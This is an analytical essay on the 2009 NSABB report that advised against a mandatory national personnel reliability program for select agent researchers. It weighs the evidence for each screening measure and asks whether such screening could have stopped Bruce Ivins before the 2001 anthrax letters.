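# The 2009 report of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity on personnel reliability in select agent research

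## Why was the report written, and what controls already existed?

*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) is a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the United States government. Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the government regulates because it considers them a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The report deals with the insider threat, which is the theft, misuse or diversion of a select agent by someone with approved access to it. The board advised against a mandatory national personnel reliability program (PRP), a formal scheme of screening and continued monitoring that may include psychological tests, medical records, drug tests, credit checks and security clearances. But it asked the government to strengthen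 the FBI check of federal databases that everyone with access to select agents already had to pass.

The NSABB advises and makes recommendations but has no power to regulate. The idea for it came from a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, known as the Fink Report (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and the board first met in June 2005. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Charter* of March 2008, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides the staff. The board's main subject is dual use research, meaning legitimate biology that someone could use to cause harm. The charter does not list vetting laboratory staff among the board's tasks, but the last item, any other issue the secretary directs, could include it.

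### The anthrax letters and the charge to the board

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing spores of *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. At a joint press conference with the FBI on 6 August 2008, Jeffrey Taylor, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, named the Army anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins as "the only person responsible for these attacks" (PBS NewsHour, 2008). Ivins had taken his own life before prosecutors could file charges, so no court ever tried the case. The accusation mattered for laboratory policy because Ivins was a scientist whose job gave him access to the bacterium.

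The government turned to the board within weeks. According to the NSABB's *Minutes of Meeting* (2008), its executive director, Amy Patterson, told members that December that two things had prompted the charge. One was the summer's publicity about a possible insider in the anthrax case, which had alarmed the public and interested Congress. The other was a *Guardian* story that British security services had intercepted up to 100 suspects posing as postgraduate students to get weapons material and expertise. That story, which Patterson showed in a slide deck, the NSABB's *Personnel Reliability* (2008), may have added urgency, but it cannot have started the work, because it ran in November. Patterson dated the charge to September 2008, and a timeline in later slides by the NSABB (2009) puts it in October.

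The government asked the board to recommend ways to make people with access to select agents more reliable. In Patterson's slides, the central question was how to balance biosecurity with "rapid progress in the life sciences". So when the board later gave great weight to the burden on research, it was addressing the question the government had asked.

Nobody briefed the board on what the investigation had found about Ivins's reliability as an employee. At their meeting on 29 April 2009, members disagreed about whether to mention the lack of a briefing in the report, and they took no action. The published version discloses it in a footnote.

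### The check in force in 2009

Before 2001, the select agent rules mainly covered shipping. A 1996 law had told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and to register anyone who sent or received them. The rules barely applied to a laboratory that kept a listed agent but never shipped it.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred "restricted persons" from shipping, possessing or receiving select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 (the Bioterrorism Response Act) extended registration to every institution that possesses or uses a select agent and added grounds for refusing a person access. The resulting rules require each institution to train its staff, keep records, secure its stocks and name a Responsible Official who answers for its compliance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), acting for the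 health department, and an inspection service of the agriculture department jointly run this system, called the Federal Select Agent Program.

The PATRIOT Act has eight restricted categories. They cover anyone who

- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- has a conviction for such a crime;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses controlled drugs unlawfully;
- is in the United States illegally;
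- is a national of a country that has repeatedly supported international terrorism, unless he or she is a permanent US resident;
- has a formal adjudication as a "mental defective" or a past commitment to a mental institution; or
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

Most of these categories depend on a recorded fact, but the three in the Bioterrorism Response Act require only that a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspect the person of having committed one of a list of terrorist crimes, being knowingly involved with an organisation that engages in terrorism or intentional violence, or being an agent of a foreign power.

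The Security Risk Assessment (SRA) checks whether someone falls into any of the eleven categories. The Responsible Official adds the person to the institution's registration, and the CDC or its agriculture counterpart issues an identifying number. The applicant then sends fingerprints to the FBI, along with a form disclosing any criminal history, illegal drug use, history of mental illness and dishonourable discharge. Naturalised citizens and permanent residents also give their immigration status and country of birth. The result is "approved" or "restricted", generally within 45 days, and a restricted applicant can appeal.

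After receiving an applicant's form, the FBI searched many databases, including the National Crime Information Center's files (on wanted persons, protection orders, sex offenders, gangs and terrorist organisations, among others), an index of state and local criminal histories, the terrorist screening database with the no-fly list, and its own case files. For applicants born abroad, it searched ten more, mostly on immigration. None of these was a medical, credit or employment database, so the check appears to have depended heavily on what applicants chose to write on the form about their psychiatric history.

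Robbin Weyant, who headed the CDC's select agent division, gave the board these figures. The FBI had processed 28,593 requests from the start of the programme to October 2008, some of them repeat requests for the same person. It cleared 27,282. About 1,000 applicants dropped out during the process, and 158 were restricted, of whom 51 appealed and 21 won. Criminal convictions accounted for 68 per cent of the restrictions in cases where the CDC was the regulator. In December 2008, about 13,000 people with current approval were working with select agents.

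An approval lasted five years, but Responsible Officials needed a new one whenever their institution renewed its registration, at least every three years. The board worried at first that an approved person could be convicted of a crime or develop a drug habit during those five years without anyone noticing. It then learned that the FBI received an automatic alert whenever police arrested and fingerprinted an approved person. The FBI had also recently begun to check the names of all approved people against the terrorist watchlist and other databases about every six months, though these checks were not yet a formal part of the SRA.

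The law allowed the FBI to check only whether an applicant fell into one of the eleven categories. Kristine Beardsley, an FBI agent who sat with the board as a non-voting member, called this limit the "sole purpose clause". A scientist who frightened colleagues but had no arrest, psychiatric commitment or suspicious association would pass.

### What a full personnel reliability program adds

PRPs come from the nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, where they are part of a "surety" system that also covers physical security, safety and stock counts. By 2009 some select agent laboratories, most of them federal, had PRPs too. In December 2008 Kenneth Cole told the board about the Defense Department's biological PRP, which the Army had shaped, and Terry Creque and Eric Gard described the Energy Department's.

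The Defense Department required its programme for anyone with unescorted access to the agents, as well as for security guards, people who issued keys, and drivers who moved the agents without an escort. A certifying official, usually the person's direct supervisor, decided who was fit and continued to monitor them. Two people had to use separate keys to open the refrigerator or cabinet that held reference stocks.

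The Energy Department's general scheme, built for nuclear work, required a "Q" clearance (which covers material up to Top Secret), a new security questionnaire every year, signed waivers for medical and drug testing, and training in spotting and reporting odd behaviour. Its Livermore laboratory ran a lighter version for select agents. Livermore dropped the clearance because it needed to recruit some of its biologists abroad. It also dropped the polygraph and replaced the written psychological evaluation with a yearly interview. The three regimes compare as follows, based on the figures and descriptions that the speakers gave the NSABB.

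| | SRA | Defense Department PRP | Livermore's select agent PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | About 13,000 | About 706 | 12 at biosafety level 2, 4 at level 3 |
| Background | Search of federal databases | Investigation comparable to that for a Secret clearance | Yearly security review by the laboratory |
| Mental health | Applicant's own disclosure | Yearly review of medical records, with a psychological review if the medical officer wants one | Yearly interview with a psychologist |
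| Drugs | Applicant's own disclosure | Urine tests | Random drug and alcohol tests |
| Between checks | Arrest alerts and database cross-checks | Monitoring by the supervisor, self-reports, reports by colleagues | Continuous evaluation |

Cole thought one of the biggest differences between a clearance investigation and an SRA was that clearance investigators interview people who know the candidate socially about his or her dependability. Gard valued the local monitoring because money troubles and emotional crises can arise quickly, and even a Top Secret background check goes out of date. Both men made modest claims for these measures. Cole granted that no system stops a determined insider, and presented the Army's layers as a way to reduce the risk.

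### From an "optimal PRP" to advice against one

The board gave the work to a group of its own members, led by the board's chair, Dennis Kasper of Harvard Medical School. The group began with eleven voting members and had twelve by April 2009. The published roster lists fourteen. The two extra names are John Gordon, a retired Air Force general, and William Studeman, a retired admiral. Neither is listed as attending the board's meetings in December or on 29 April.

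Most of the others were academic scientists, and several ran laboratories or departments. Stanley Lemon directed an institute at the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, whose new national laboratory would work at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. He was helping to write advice on rules that could bind his own institution, and he also presented Galveston's plans for a reliability programme to the board's public consultation. Members like Lemon knew first-hand how a new rule would affect a laboratory, and they also stood to bear the burden of complying with it. Thirteen government offices and agencies, together with the intelligence community, sent non-voting representatives, including Weyant, whose division ran the check under review.

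The group heard from the people who ran existing programmes at the CDC, NIH, the Army, the Energy Department and Battelle, a private contractor. It also received a classified briefing from the intelligence community and consulted experts in psychological assessment. The report was originally due to reach the government on 20 January 2009, but in December two members said the group needed more time.

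At that stage the group was designing a programme. The slides that the NSABB (2008) discussed on 10 December outline "An Optimal Personnel Reliability Program", with guiding principles, aims, key features and a plan for evaluation, though the section on features was still empty. The programme was to apply to everyone who needed unescorted access to select agents. In the discussion that day, Lemon feared that young scientists would pick an easier career, and wanted any programme to start from the local institution. But Claire Fraser-Liggett, a genome scientist, warned that if universities had laxer rules than the military, a single incident on a campus would put all academic research at risk.

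The design was still under consideration on 3 April 2009, when between 180 and 200 people attended the public consultation in Bethesda, Maryland. Kasper (2009), in *NSABB Working Group on Personnel Reliability*, again presented an optimal PRP for everyone with unescorted access and told the audience that the insider threat "is real". But the same slides included a new concern that a "one-size-fits-all approach" might not suit every kind of research. Fifteen invited speakers then discussed which traits make a person trustworthy and whether anyone can measure them. According to the board's summary, participants generally favored proceeding with caution.

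Twenty-six days later the working group brought the full board a draft that called a national PRP "unnecessary at this time", on the grounds that the rules were already much stronger, that there was little evidence of a PRP's value and that it would harm research. The change was so abrupt that NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, April 2009* (2009) still announced the meeting as one about "an optimal program of personnel reliability". No minutes record when the group made the decision. The consultation probably strengthened doubts that some members had voiced since December. The group had also never settled what its programme would contain, so it had no finished proposal to withdraw. Some of the earlier wording survived. In December, trustworthy behaviour by approved staff was the "vision" of a PRP, and the published report uses nearly the same sentence to describe a goal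 for every institution.

The NSABB approved the draft on 29 April by 14 votes to 0, with no abstentions, although its *Minutes of Meeting* (2009) list fifteen voting members as present. Members expected about nine minor amendments to follow. These included protection against retaliatory or frivolous reports by colleagues, a call for faster security risk assessments, a statement that no personnel reliability program gives complete security, and softer claims about how easy it is to find select agents in nature.

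The board scheduled a ninety-minute telephone meeting on 27 May to vote on the changes. The public could comment during the call but had little chance to comment in writing, because the Federal Register notice, *Office of Biotechnology Activities, Office of Science Policy, Office of the Director* (2009), appeared on the day of the call and gave the previous day as the deadline for written comments. The final report is dated May 2009.

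## Why did the board advise against a national screening programme?

The board's case against a mandatory national PRP has four premises:

1. Since 2001 the government had greatly strengthened the select agent rules, and the SRA already covered many aspects of reliability.
2. Institutions already screened people before giving them access.
3. There was little evidence that the extra measures in a PRP could identify an insider who meant harm.
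4. A PRP would probably drive researchers out of the field, or out of the country, and so weaken the defence against epidemics and bioterrorism.

The NSABB concluded that a national personnel reliability programme was unnecessary for the time being and could well do more harm than an insider would. Its report lists the statements about the rules, local screening and the evidence as formal findings. The fourth finding is that the people the board consulted often cited engaged leadership within an institution as the most effective protection. The board gave the claim about driving researchers away as one of three reasons for its advice, but did not list it as a finding.

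The board also judged the insider threat "very likely to be quite small based on history", so it was weighing a small risk against a likely burden. Its argument depends most on the evidence about whether screening works. Because a single insider could do great harm with a pathogen, even a heavy burden might be justified if screening reliably caught such people, but no burden would be if it caught none.

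### How pathogens differ from nuclear and chemical material

PRPs had been normal in weapons work for decades, so the board had to explain why biology was different. Most select agents occur in nature, and someone could isolate them from soil or an infected animal without entering a laboratory (smallpox virus, which survives only in two official repositories, is an exception). Most also multiply, whereas nuclear and chemical materials exist in fixed quantities. A thief could grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, which makes accurate inventories very hard to keep. The board also cited a difference in working culture. Nuclear research began as classified work by people used to strict security, while nearly all select agent research is unclassified and much of it happens in universities.

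Pathogens can be cultivated from nature, which limits what any laboratory control can achieve. But this argument counts equally against locks and the SRA, which the board wanted to keep. According to the NSABB's minutes of the 29 April 2009 meeting, a member of the public objected that the draft treated cultivation from nature as the main route to a pathogen, and said that people had more commonly obtained one by theft or from laboratory stocks.

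The minutes give no examples, but *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes one that fits. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a falsified letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial culture collection. Harris was an outsider, so no personnel reliability programme would have covered him. The board could fairly have replied that a pathogen from a laboratory need not have been obtained by someone who worked there. Instead, it softened its wording and kept the more modest claim that perfect laboratory security would only partly reduce the risk.

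Pathogens multiply, which seems to count in favour of a personnel reliability programme. If a stock count cannot reveal that a drop of culture is missing, a laboratory has to rely more on the people who handle it. The official loss figures have the same limitation. Institutions filed 727 reports of theft, loss or release between 2004 and 2010, and Morse notes that none concerned a theft. This is somewhat reassuring, but if an insider had grown a copy and left the original in the freezer, the institution would have had no missing stock to report.

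### Six desirable characteristics

Before it looked at particular tests, the board listed what it would want in a person with access to select agents:

- no conviction for a felony;
- no links to terrorism, at home or abroad;
- no past misconduct in research or other professional work;
- emotional stability and sound judgment;
- a positive attitude to safety, security and standard procedures;
- no particular vulnerability to coercion.

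Federal databases can help identify convictions and terrorist ties. The board thought institutions were better placed to judge the other four characteristics, but it found some of them extremely hard to measure objectively. Assessments of emotional stability are subjective, and a person's stability changes with events in their life. Vulnerability to coercion is hard even to describe. Heavy debt, an affair or many foreign contacts might give a blackmailer leverage, but plenty of people with all three would never give in.

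Even measuring these characteristics well might not help, because nobody had shown that people who lack them are more likely to misuse a pathogen. Participants in the April consultation asked whether a scientist who had breached research integrity was more of a security threat. In its slides on the consultation, the NSABB (2009) wrote "Unreliability ≠ will engage in bioterrorism". The board also found no objective rule for deciding from assessment results whether someone is reliable.

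### The verdict on each measure

Later in 2009, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined many of the same questions in the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*. The committee knew the board's report and drew on the same public consultation, so its agreement with the board is not fully independent. But it examined the research on testing more closely than the board had.

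The board vigorously debated psychological testing. A proper scheme would use questionnaires, professional interviews and complete medical records to set a baseline for each person, then repeat the tests to detect changes. The board accepted that such tests can detect major mental illness and that airlines and the nuclear industry use them. It thought they were much worse at detecting subtle problems, and considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to identify malicious intent. The tests would also be expensive, and most universities lacked the means to run them or handle the legal and privacy problems.

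The National Research Council cited a review which found that mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. Even a perfect test for mental illness would therefore be a poor way to identify terrorists. Terrorists typically have a cause and comrades, though, so this result may not apply to a lone scientist with a grievance. The committee also considered integrity tests, which cover honesty and attitudes to theft. These predict ordinary misconduct at work, but no research had linked the scores to offences that matter for national security.

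A security clearance investigation goes beyond the SRA into a person's finances, drinking, drug use, personal conduct and foreign ties, partly to find anything that might make them vulnerable to coercion. The board called inferring a security risk from such facts inexact at best. Clearances are also expensive and typically take months, and the board expected them to deter academic researchers.

The board did not address one reply to this in its verdict. The weapons-policy researcher Amy Smithson, in *Remarks of Amy E. Smithson, PhD* (2009), told the April consultation that disclosure itself protects people. Someone whose employer already knows an embarrassing secret can tell a blackmailer so. This protection does not depend on predicting who would give in, so it does not matter here that such predictions are inexact. Smithson conceded that a blackmailer could still threaten to make the secret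 public.

The board agreed that a person in debt might sell access to a pathogen, but it thought credit checks "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability, because people who work with select agents range from graduate students to tenured professors and their finances vary so much. State or local law might also forbid employers to use the checks. The National Research Council likewise advised against adding them to the SRA, because nobody could say what level of debt should disqualify someone. It cited a study of Americans who had spied for other countries. Money was the only motive for 74 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 7 per cent (a single person) of those who began in 1990 or later. The council did think that sudden, unexplained wealth was worth noticing in existing staff.

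**Medical examinations** check that a person can work safely, for instance while wearing a respirator. The board approved of them for that purpose in high-containment laboratories, but saw no evidence that they protect against an insider.

The board listed polygraphs and drug tests among the measures it had examined but published no separate verdict on either. The National Research Council rejected the polygraph for security screening as too inaccurate. It lacked the evidence to say that drug tests would significantly reduce the insider threat, but it thought illegal drug use revealed something about a person's judgment, and suggested considering a mandatory test for people who work with the most dangerous agents.

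### Why rare threats defeat good tests

Even an accurate test performs badly when almost nobody is guilty. The following illustration is not the board's own. Suppose that 10,000 people have approval and that one of them plans to misuse a pathogen. A test catches 90 per cent of such people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. Nobody has shown that any test for malicious intent is that good. On average, the results would be:

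| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Innocent | 500 | 9,499 | 9,999 |

The chance that a flagged person is the threat is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 500), or about 1 in 557. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of innocent people, it would still flag ten of them, and the chance would be about 1 in 12.

The National Research Council made the same point with an example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Reducing that number to about 40 would mean missing eight of the spies.

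This is a strong argument against using such a test to exclude people automatically, as the SRA does with its barred categories, where an appeal can correct only factual errors. It is weaker against a scheme like the Defense Department's PRP, in which an official considers each case. In the illustration, a flag makes a person 18 times as likely to be the threat, which might justify a closer look. But somebody would then have to investigate 500 people to identify the one threat, and the board had found no objective way to do that.

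### What the low rejection rate means

The board's main evidence that institutions already screen their staff was that fewer than 1 per cent of SRA applicants were found to fall into a barred category. The board suggested that personnel offices and Responsible Officials had already turned unsuitable people away, or that the prospect of the check had put them off. In its executive summary, it credited institutions with doing an "extremely effective job" of screening.

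The barred categories are so narrow, however, that the figure might be just as low if no institution screened anyone. Few people who reach a job in a microbiology laboratory are fugitives or have a serious criminal conviction. The board could not separate the two explanations because it didn't know how many candidates would have fallen into a barred category without local screening. The National Research Council looked at slightly later numbers, 192 rejections among 31,349 applications, and said they could mean either that local screening worked or that the SRA was too lax. The council used this uncertainty to answer people who thought the low rate proved the SRA was flawed, but it also undermines the board's more favourable conclusion.

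The idea that the check deters people has a little more support. Weyant and Snyder, in *NSABB Briefing*, counted about seven cancelled applications for every rejection. Some applicants may have withdrawn because they expected to fail and others because they changed jobs, but the slides don't list the reasons.

Even if the board was right about local screening, the statistic is evidence only that institutions filter out people with disqualifying records, not that they can spot emotional instability or vulnerability to coercion, which the SRA does not test for. The board had better evidence from biosafety level 4 laboratories, most of which already had reliability measures beyond the SRA. However, there were few such laboratories, and only two full-suit ones outside the federal government.

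### The missing nuclear record

At the meeting on 29 April, a member of the public objected that the draft did not mention the 50-year history of military PRPs in the nuclear field. The published report cites no study of that history either. Smithson had already told the board on 3 April that it should be able to find data on the track record of such programmes at nuclear facilities and law-enforcement agencies. Smithson presented no such data, but agreed that scientists would be unlikely to accept a programme without proof of its value.

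The board could have replied that nuclear workers expect strict security and university biologists do not, so results from one group might not apply to the other. It could also have said that a long record without incidents is hard to interpret because, as it notes in its guiding principles, nobody can usually know what a reliability measure has prevented. Another speaker on 29 April remarked that secrets had not necessarily been safer where organisations such as the Defense Department had tried PRPs. These are good reasons to expect the nuclear evidence to be inconclusive, but they don't justify leaving it out. Figures on how many people the programmes had disqualified, and why, could at least have shown the staff losses a PRP causes.

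Another objection raised that day was that, with so few incidents, a lack of evidence that PRPs work does not show that they fail. The board could answer that it had never said they fail, only that the evidence was insufficient to justify a significant burden. That position requires those who want a new rule to prove their case, which is reasonable when the rule's burdens are clear and its benefits are not. But the board's confidence that the threat was small rested on the same few incidents, and its evidence on the burdens was not strong either.

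### Would a PRP drive researchers away?

The board feared that a national personnel reliability programme (PRP) would lead talented young scientists, who have other choices, to pick fields with fewer rules, and that some research would move abroad. It added that a PRP might cut select agent researchers off from other scientists and so make an insider attack more likely. Its evidence came mostly from people at the consultation. One panellist said that his organisation's PRP had been a "culture shock" for people who joined his laboratory, and others reported that recruitment was harder under stricter programmes.

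Better data appeared later, but they concern the rules already in force, not a PRP. Morse, a CDC scientist who had co-chaired the committee that designed the original select agent rules, judged that much of the evidence of harm was anecdotal. The most systematic study he reviewed, by Dias and colleagues, counted papers per million dollars of research funding before and after 2002. The number fell from 17 to 3 for the anthrax bacterium and from 14 to 6 for Ebola virus. It fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium used as a control. The larger falls for regulated agents fit the board's worry. But the study did not separate the effect of the rules from the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment work, and funding for select agent research had grown after 2001.

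The same study found that more institutions were taking part after the new laws and that new scientists had entered the field, although many did not stay. So the existing rules probably made research slower and more expensive without driving most scientists away. A PRP would intrude much further into people's private lives and might have a larger effect, but nobody had measured it. The National Research Council took seriously the fear that intrusive screening makes insiders resentful, but found no clear evidence that screening changes how successful applicants later behave.

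### The evidence for engaged leadership

The board applied a lower standard of evidence to its preferred alternative, engaged leadership. It had criticized psychological tests for a lack of evidence that they predict anything, but it supported engaged leadership because many of the people it consulted had recommended it. It cited no study showing that attentive supervisors detect insider threats.

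The National Research Council provided some of the missing support. Research on espionage, workplace violence and terrorism suggests that people rarely act on impulse and that most give signals beforehand, which colleagues are likely to miss without training. The council's committee therefore trusted monitoring people at work more than testing them in advance. Monitoring can also raise false alarms, and their rate is unknown because studies of people who caused harm don't measure how many harmless colleagues behave the same way. But a false alarm can lead to a conversation or a temporary change of duties, which harms a scientist much less than a permanent ban.

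This kind of monitoring is also a standard part of a PRP. Smithson said that supervisors in the nuclear programme answer 16 yes-or-no questions about a worker, including whether the worker has been persistently disgruntled or has threatened to harm someone. The board assessed tests and background checks, but it gave no separate reason for rejecting a national requirement to monitor staff.

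## Would the rejected screening have stopped Bruce Ivins?

The board judged these measures without a briefing on Ivins's record as an employee. The NSABB's report never names him and refers only to "a U.S. scientist working in a federal research facility". According to the NSABB's April minutes, members had disagreed about disclosing the lack of a briefing because nobody knew whether it left a gap in the working group's knowledge.

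Reporters had asked since August 2008 how Ivins kept a security clearance, but his psychiatric records were under seal. In July 2009, two months after the board published its report, Royce Lamberth, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, authorised a panel to examine Ivins's mental health. The judge wanted lessons that might help prevent future bioterrorism, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The public did not see the panel's findings until March 2011.

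### What the court-authorised panel found

The nine members of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a University of Virginia psychiatrist who had advised the FBI during the anthrax investigation. Saathoff proposed the panel, and the FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses, according to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. The members volunteered their time, and Saathoff said that no government agency had reviewed or altered the report before the panel completed it.

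The panel had medical records going back to 1978, two years before the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, hired Ivins. The Associated Press' *Panel* reports the panel's finding that Ivins already had a long history of diagnosable mental illness in 1980. About a year before joining the institute, he had seen a psychiatrist and revealed a dangerous side of himself to her. He gave her name on disclosure forms and signed several waivers of his medical privacy, yet background investigators neither interviewed her nor read her records. He also left his psychiatric history off the medical forms he had to fill in each year.

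The panel concluded that Ivins should never have had access. His history would have ruled out the Secret clearance he needed to work with anthrax. This argument requires only that someone apply the clearance rules to facts that were "readily available in the medical record" (panel report, quoted in Ryan, 2011, *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable*), not that anyone foresee the letters. The published report omits the most sensitive medical details, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming the notes from before 1980 were.

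On vetting, the panel recommended that the military require medical waivers from everyone seeking or keeping a clearance, and that background investigators learn to recognise signs of mental illness and follow them up. Waivers alone would have changed nothing in this case, because Ivins had signed several and nobody used them.

### Ivins's vetting and access

A measure could have prevented the attacks only if it worked before September 2001. The dates below come mostly from Army statements to the Associated Press and from documents collected by Rockwood (2011) in *The Anthrax Files*.

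| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Earliest medical records that the panel reviewed |
| 1980 | The Army institute hires Ivins; the federal personnel office runs background checks at the time |
| Autumn 2001 | The anthrax letters |
| 2003 | The institute adopts an Army "biosurety" programme |
| September 2004 | The Army grants Ivins a security clearance |
| March 2005 | The FBI questions him; he then spends several months out of the biocontainment suites |
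| November 2007 | The FBI searches his home; the Army ends his access to the strain used in the letters |
| March 2008 | The Army suspends his access to all laboratories after he fails to report an accident promptly |
| July 2008 | He threatens to kill colleagues, enters psychiatric care under an involuntary commitment, and later takes a fatal overdose |

In 2001 the Army's controls were weak. PBS's *Secret Reports* describes an audit of Fort Detrick which found that two of the three laboratories there did not know about an Army regulation in force on hazardous biological materials, and that the third ignored it as outdated. The biosurety programme of 2003 was much stricter. The board's definition of biosurety includes personnel reliability, so Ivins probably worked under some version of a PRP from about that year. He kept his access for roughly four more years and lost it only after the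 FBI searched his home.

Ivins's removal from the suites in 2005 is the only sign that someone at the institute acted earlier. He wrote to a friend that the FBI interview had left him "crushed" and that he "had to be taken out." Whoever made that decision later let him return.

Accounts conflict on when Ivins's access ended. ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect*, relying on the Washington Post, reported that he could work in the most dangerous laboratories until 10 July 2008. The Army's later account is more specific and probably right. A colleague remembered Ivins at a vaccine briefing that day, which is consistent with his still coming to work after he could no longer enter the laboratories.

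### What each measure could have shown

The SRA did not exist in 2001, and Ivins would have passed it if it had. It bars people who have been formally committed to a mental institution, but the National Research Council points out that depression, voluntary treatment and even a voluntary stay in hospital do not count. Ivins also told prosecutors in 2008 that he had burgled two houses of Kappa Kappa Gamma, a women's student society he was obsessed with, and had vandalised the car of a former colleague who belonged to it. But the SRA screens for indictments and convictions, and there is no sign that he had either.

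The board wanted to add suspected domestic terrorism to the grounds for refusing access. That might have barred Ivins once the FBI suspected him, years after the anthrax letters. Even then, the FBI might not have tried to bar him. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* suggests that the FBI may have avoided a formal review of his clearance so as not to alert him.

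A security clearance investigation goes much deeper, and Ivins passed one. The Army says he received his clearance in 2004, but the panel's argument implies that he had always needed one for access, so it is unclear what clearance, if any, he held in 2001. The 2004 decision is hard to defend either way. Six months later, FBI agents questioned him about e-mails in which he had mentioned seeing a psychologist and a diagnosis of "paranoid personality disorder".

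Michael Woods, a former FBI lawyer, explained how screening misses such things in an interview carried by WUWF (2008), a public radio station. Applicants waive their medical privacy, but investigators rarely look at the records unless they see a reason to, and some just tick boxes instead of probing. After that, the system relies on people to report their own divorces and drinking problems. The Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009. The board had rejected clearances partly because it is hard to infer a security risk from someone's private life. In Ivins's case, the investigators had not collected the facts they would have needed to make that inference.

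A review of Ivins's full medical records had the best chance of stopping him. The relevant notes existed before the Army institute hired him, and he had named the psychiatrist who wrote some of them. The board treated access to complete records as one part of psychological testing and did not assess it separately. Still, if employers routinely read psychiatric notes, patients may confide less or avoid treatment. Ivins hid his history on forms his employer would see but spoke more freely to his psychiatrists, so he might have told them much less if he had known the Army would read their notes.

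Nobody knows how Ivins would have done on a psychological test in 2001. The board accepted that tests often detect major mental illness, and he had a diagnosable one. But questionnaires and interviews depend a good deal on candour, and Ivins was practised at concealment. He assured the FBI in 2005 that he did not "act out". A test might well have raised enough concern for someone to request his records, and those would have been more useful than the score.

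Reports by colleagues, which the board favoured over formal screening, failed too. The panel accused co-workers of "complacency" because many saw Ivins deteriorate in his last months at the institute, and saw a black eye he got in a drunken fall, but did nothing. Those signs came long after the attacks. Earlier, colleagues mostly saw a harmless eccentric who juggled at children's parties and wrote comic poems for people who were leaving. In *The Bruce Ivins I Knew* (Moughty, 2011), a colleague from graduate school described a "dark side", but nobody at Fort Detrick would have heard about it unless an investigator had gone looking.

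According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Ivins worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which he had not usually done. This was the one workplace sign at the critical time. A rule against working alone would have made secret preparation harder without anyone having to assess his mental state. Participants in the board's April consultation had discussed such a two-person rule and thought it would be difficult for laboratories with few staff, though video cameras might replace the second person.

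### Doubts about Ivins's guilt

All of this assumes that Ivins posted the letters. He died on 29 July 2008, before prosecutors had sought an indictment, and some of his former colleagues think the FBI was wrong. Several members of Congress, including Senator Patrick Leahy, an addressee, have doubted that he was solely responsible. The FBI's lead investigator, Edward Montooth, told Moughty (2011) that he was "very comfortable" with the evidence but had wanted a trial so that the public could judge it.

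The scientific part of the case rested on RMR-1029, a flask of spores in Ivins's care. The FBI tested samples of the same strain for genetic variants found in the letters, and the Justice Department said this work had "conclusively" identified the flask as the parent material. The FBI had asked a National Research Council committee to check its methods. The committee's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic evidence supported an association with the flask, but that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. It also noted the limits of using formal statistics to measure the strength of the match. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated".

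The FBI replied that science was only one part of its case, which also included the late nights, misleading samples that Ivins allegedly submitted, and envelopes from a batch sold near his home. The committee's review does not clear him, but it means the case against him depends heavily on circumstantial evidence that no jury ever heard.

The behavioural panel went further than its task required and endorsed the FBI's conclusion. Annette Hanson, a forensic psychiatrist, objected in The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic* that the panel had inferred guilt from psychology, and that most of its behavioural analysts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists. Hanson also saw an appearance of bias, because the organisation that convened the panel had worked with the FBI and the Defense Department. The panel denied using a "bioterrorist profile",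 according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Hanson's criticisms weaken the panel's opinion on guilt more than its findings about vetting, because whether an investigator contacted a named psychiatrist, for example, is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on who sent the letters.

If Ivins was innocent, excluding him would not have prevented the attacks. He may still have been dangerous. In July 2008 he described to a therapy group a plan involving a gun, a bulletproof vest and a list of co-workers, and agents then found a vest and hundreds of rounds of ammunition at his home. The panel believed that only his involuntary commitment had prevented a mass shooting (Reynolds, 2011, *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review*). But by then he had been under FBI pressure for more than three years, so his behaviour in 2008 is weak evidence of what anyone could have seen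 in 2001.

### Foresight or hindsight?

The panel thought the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented", in the words of the Los Angeles Times, quoted in KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). In the panel's view, the warning signs were on file, Ivins had given permission to examine them, and one conversation with his former psychiatrist might have ended his access to anthrax twenty years before the letters were sent.

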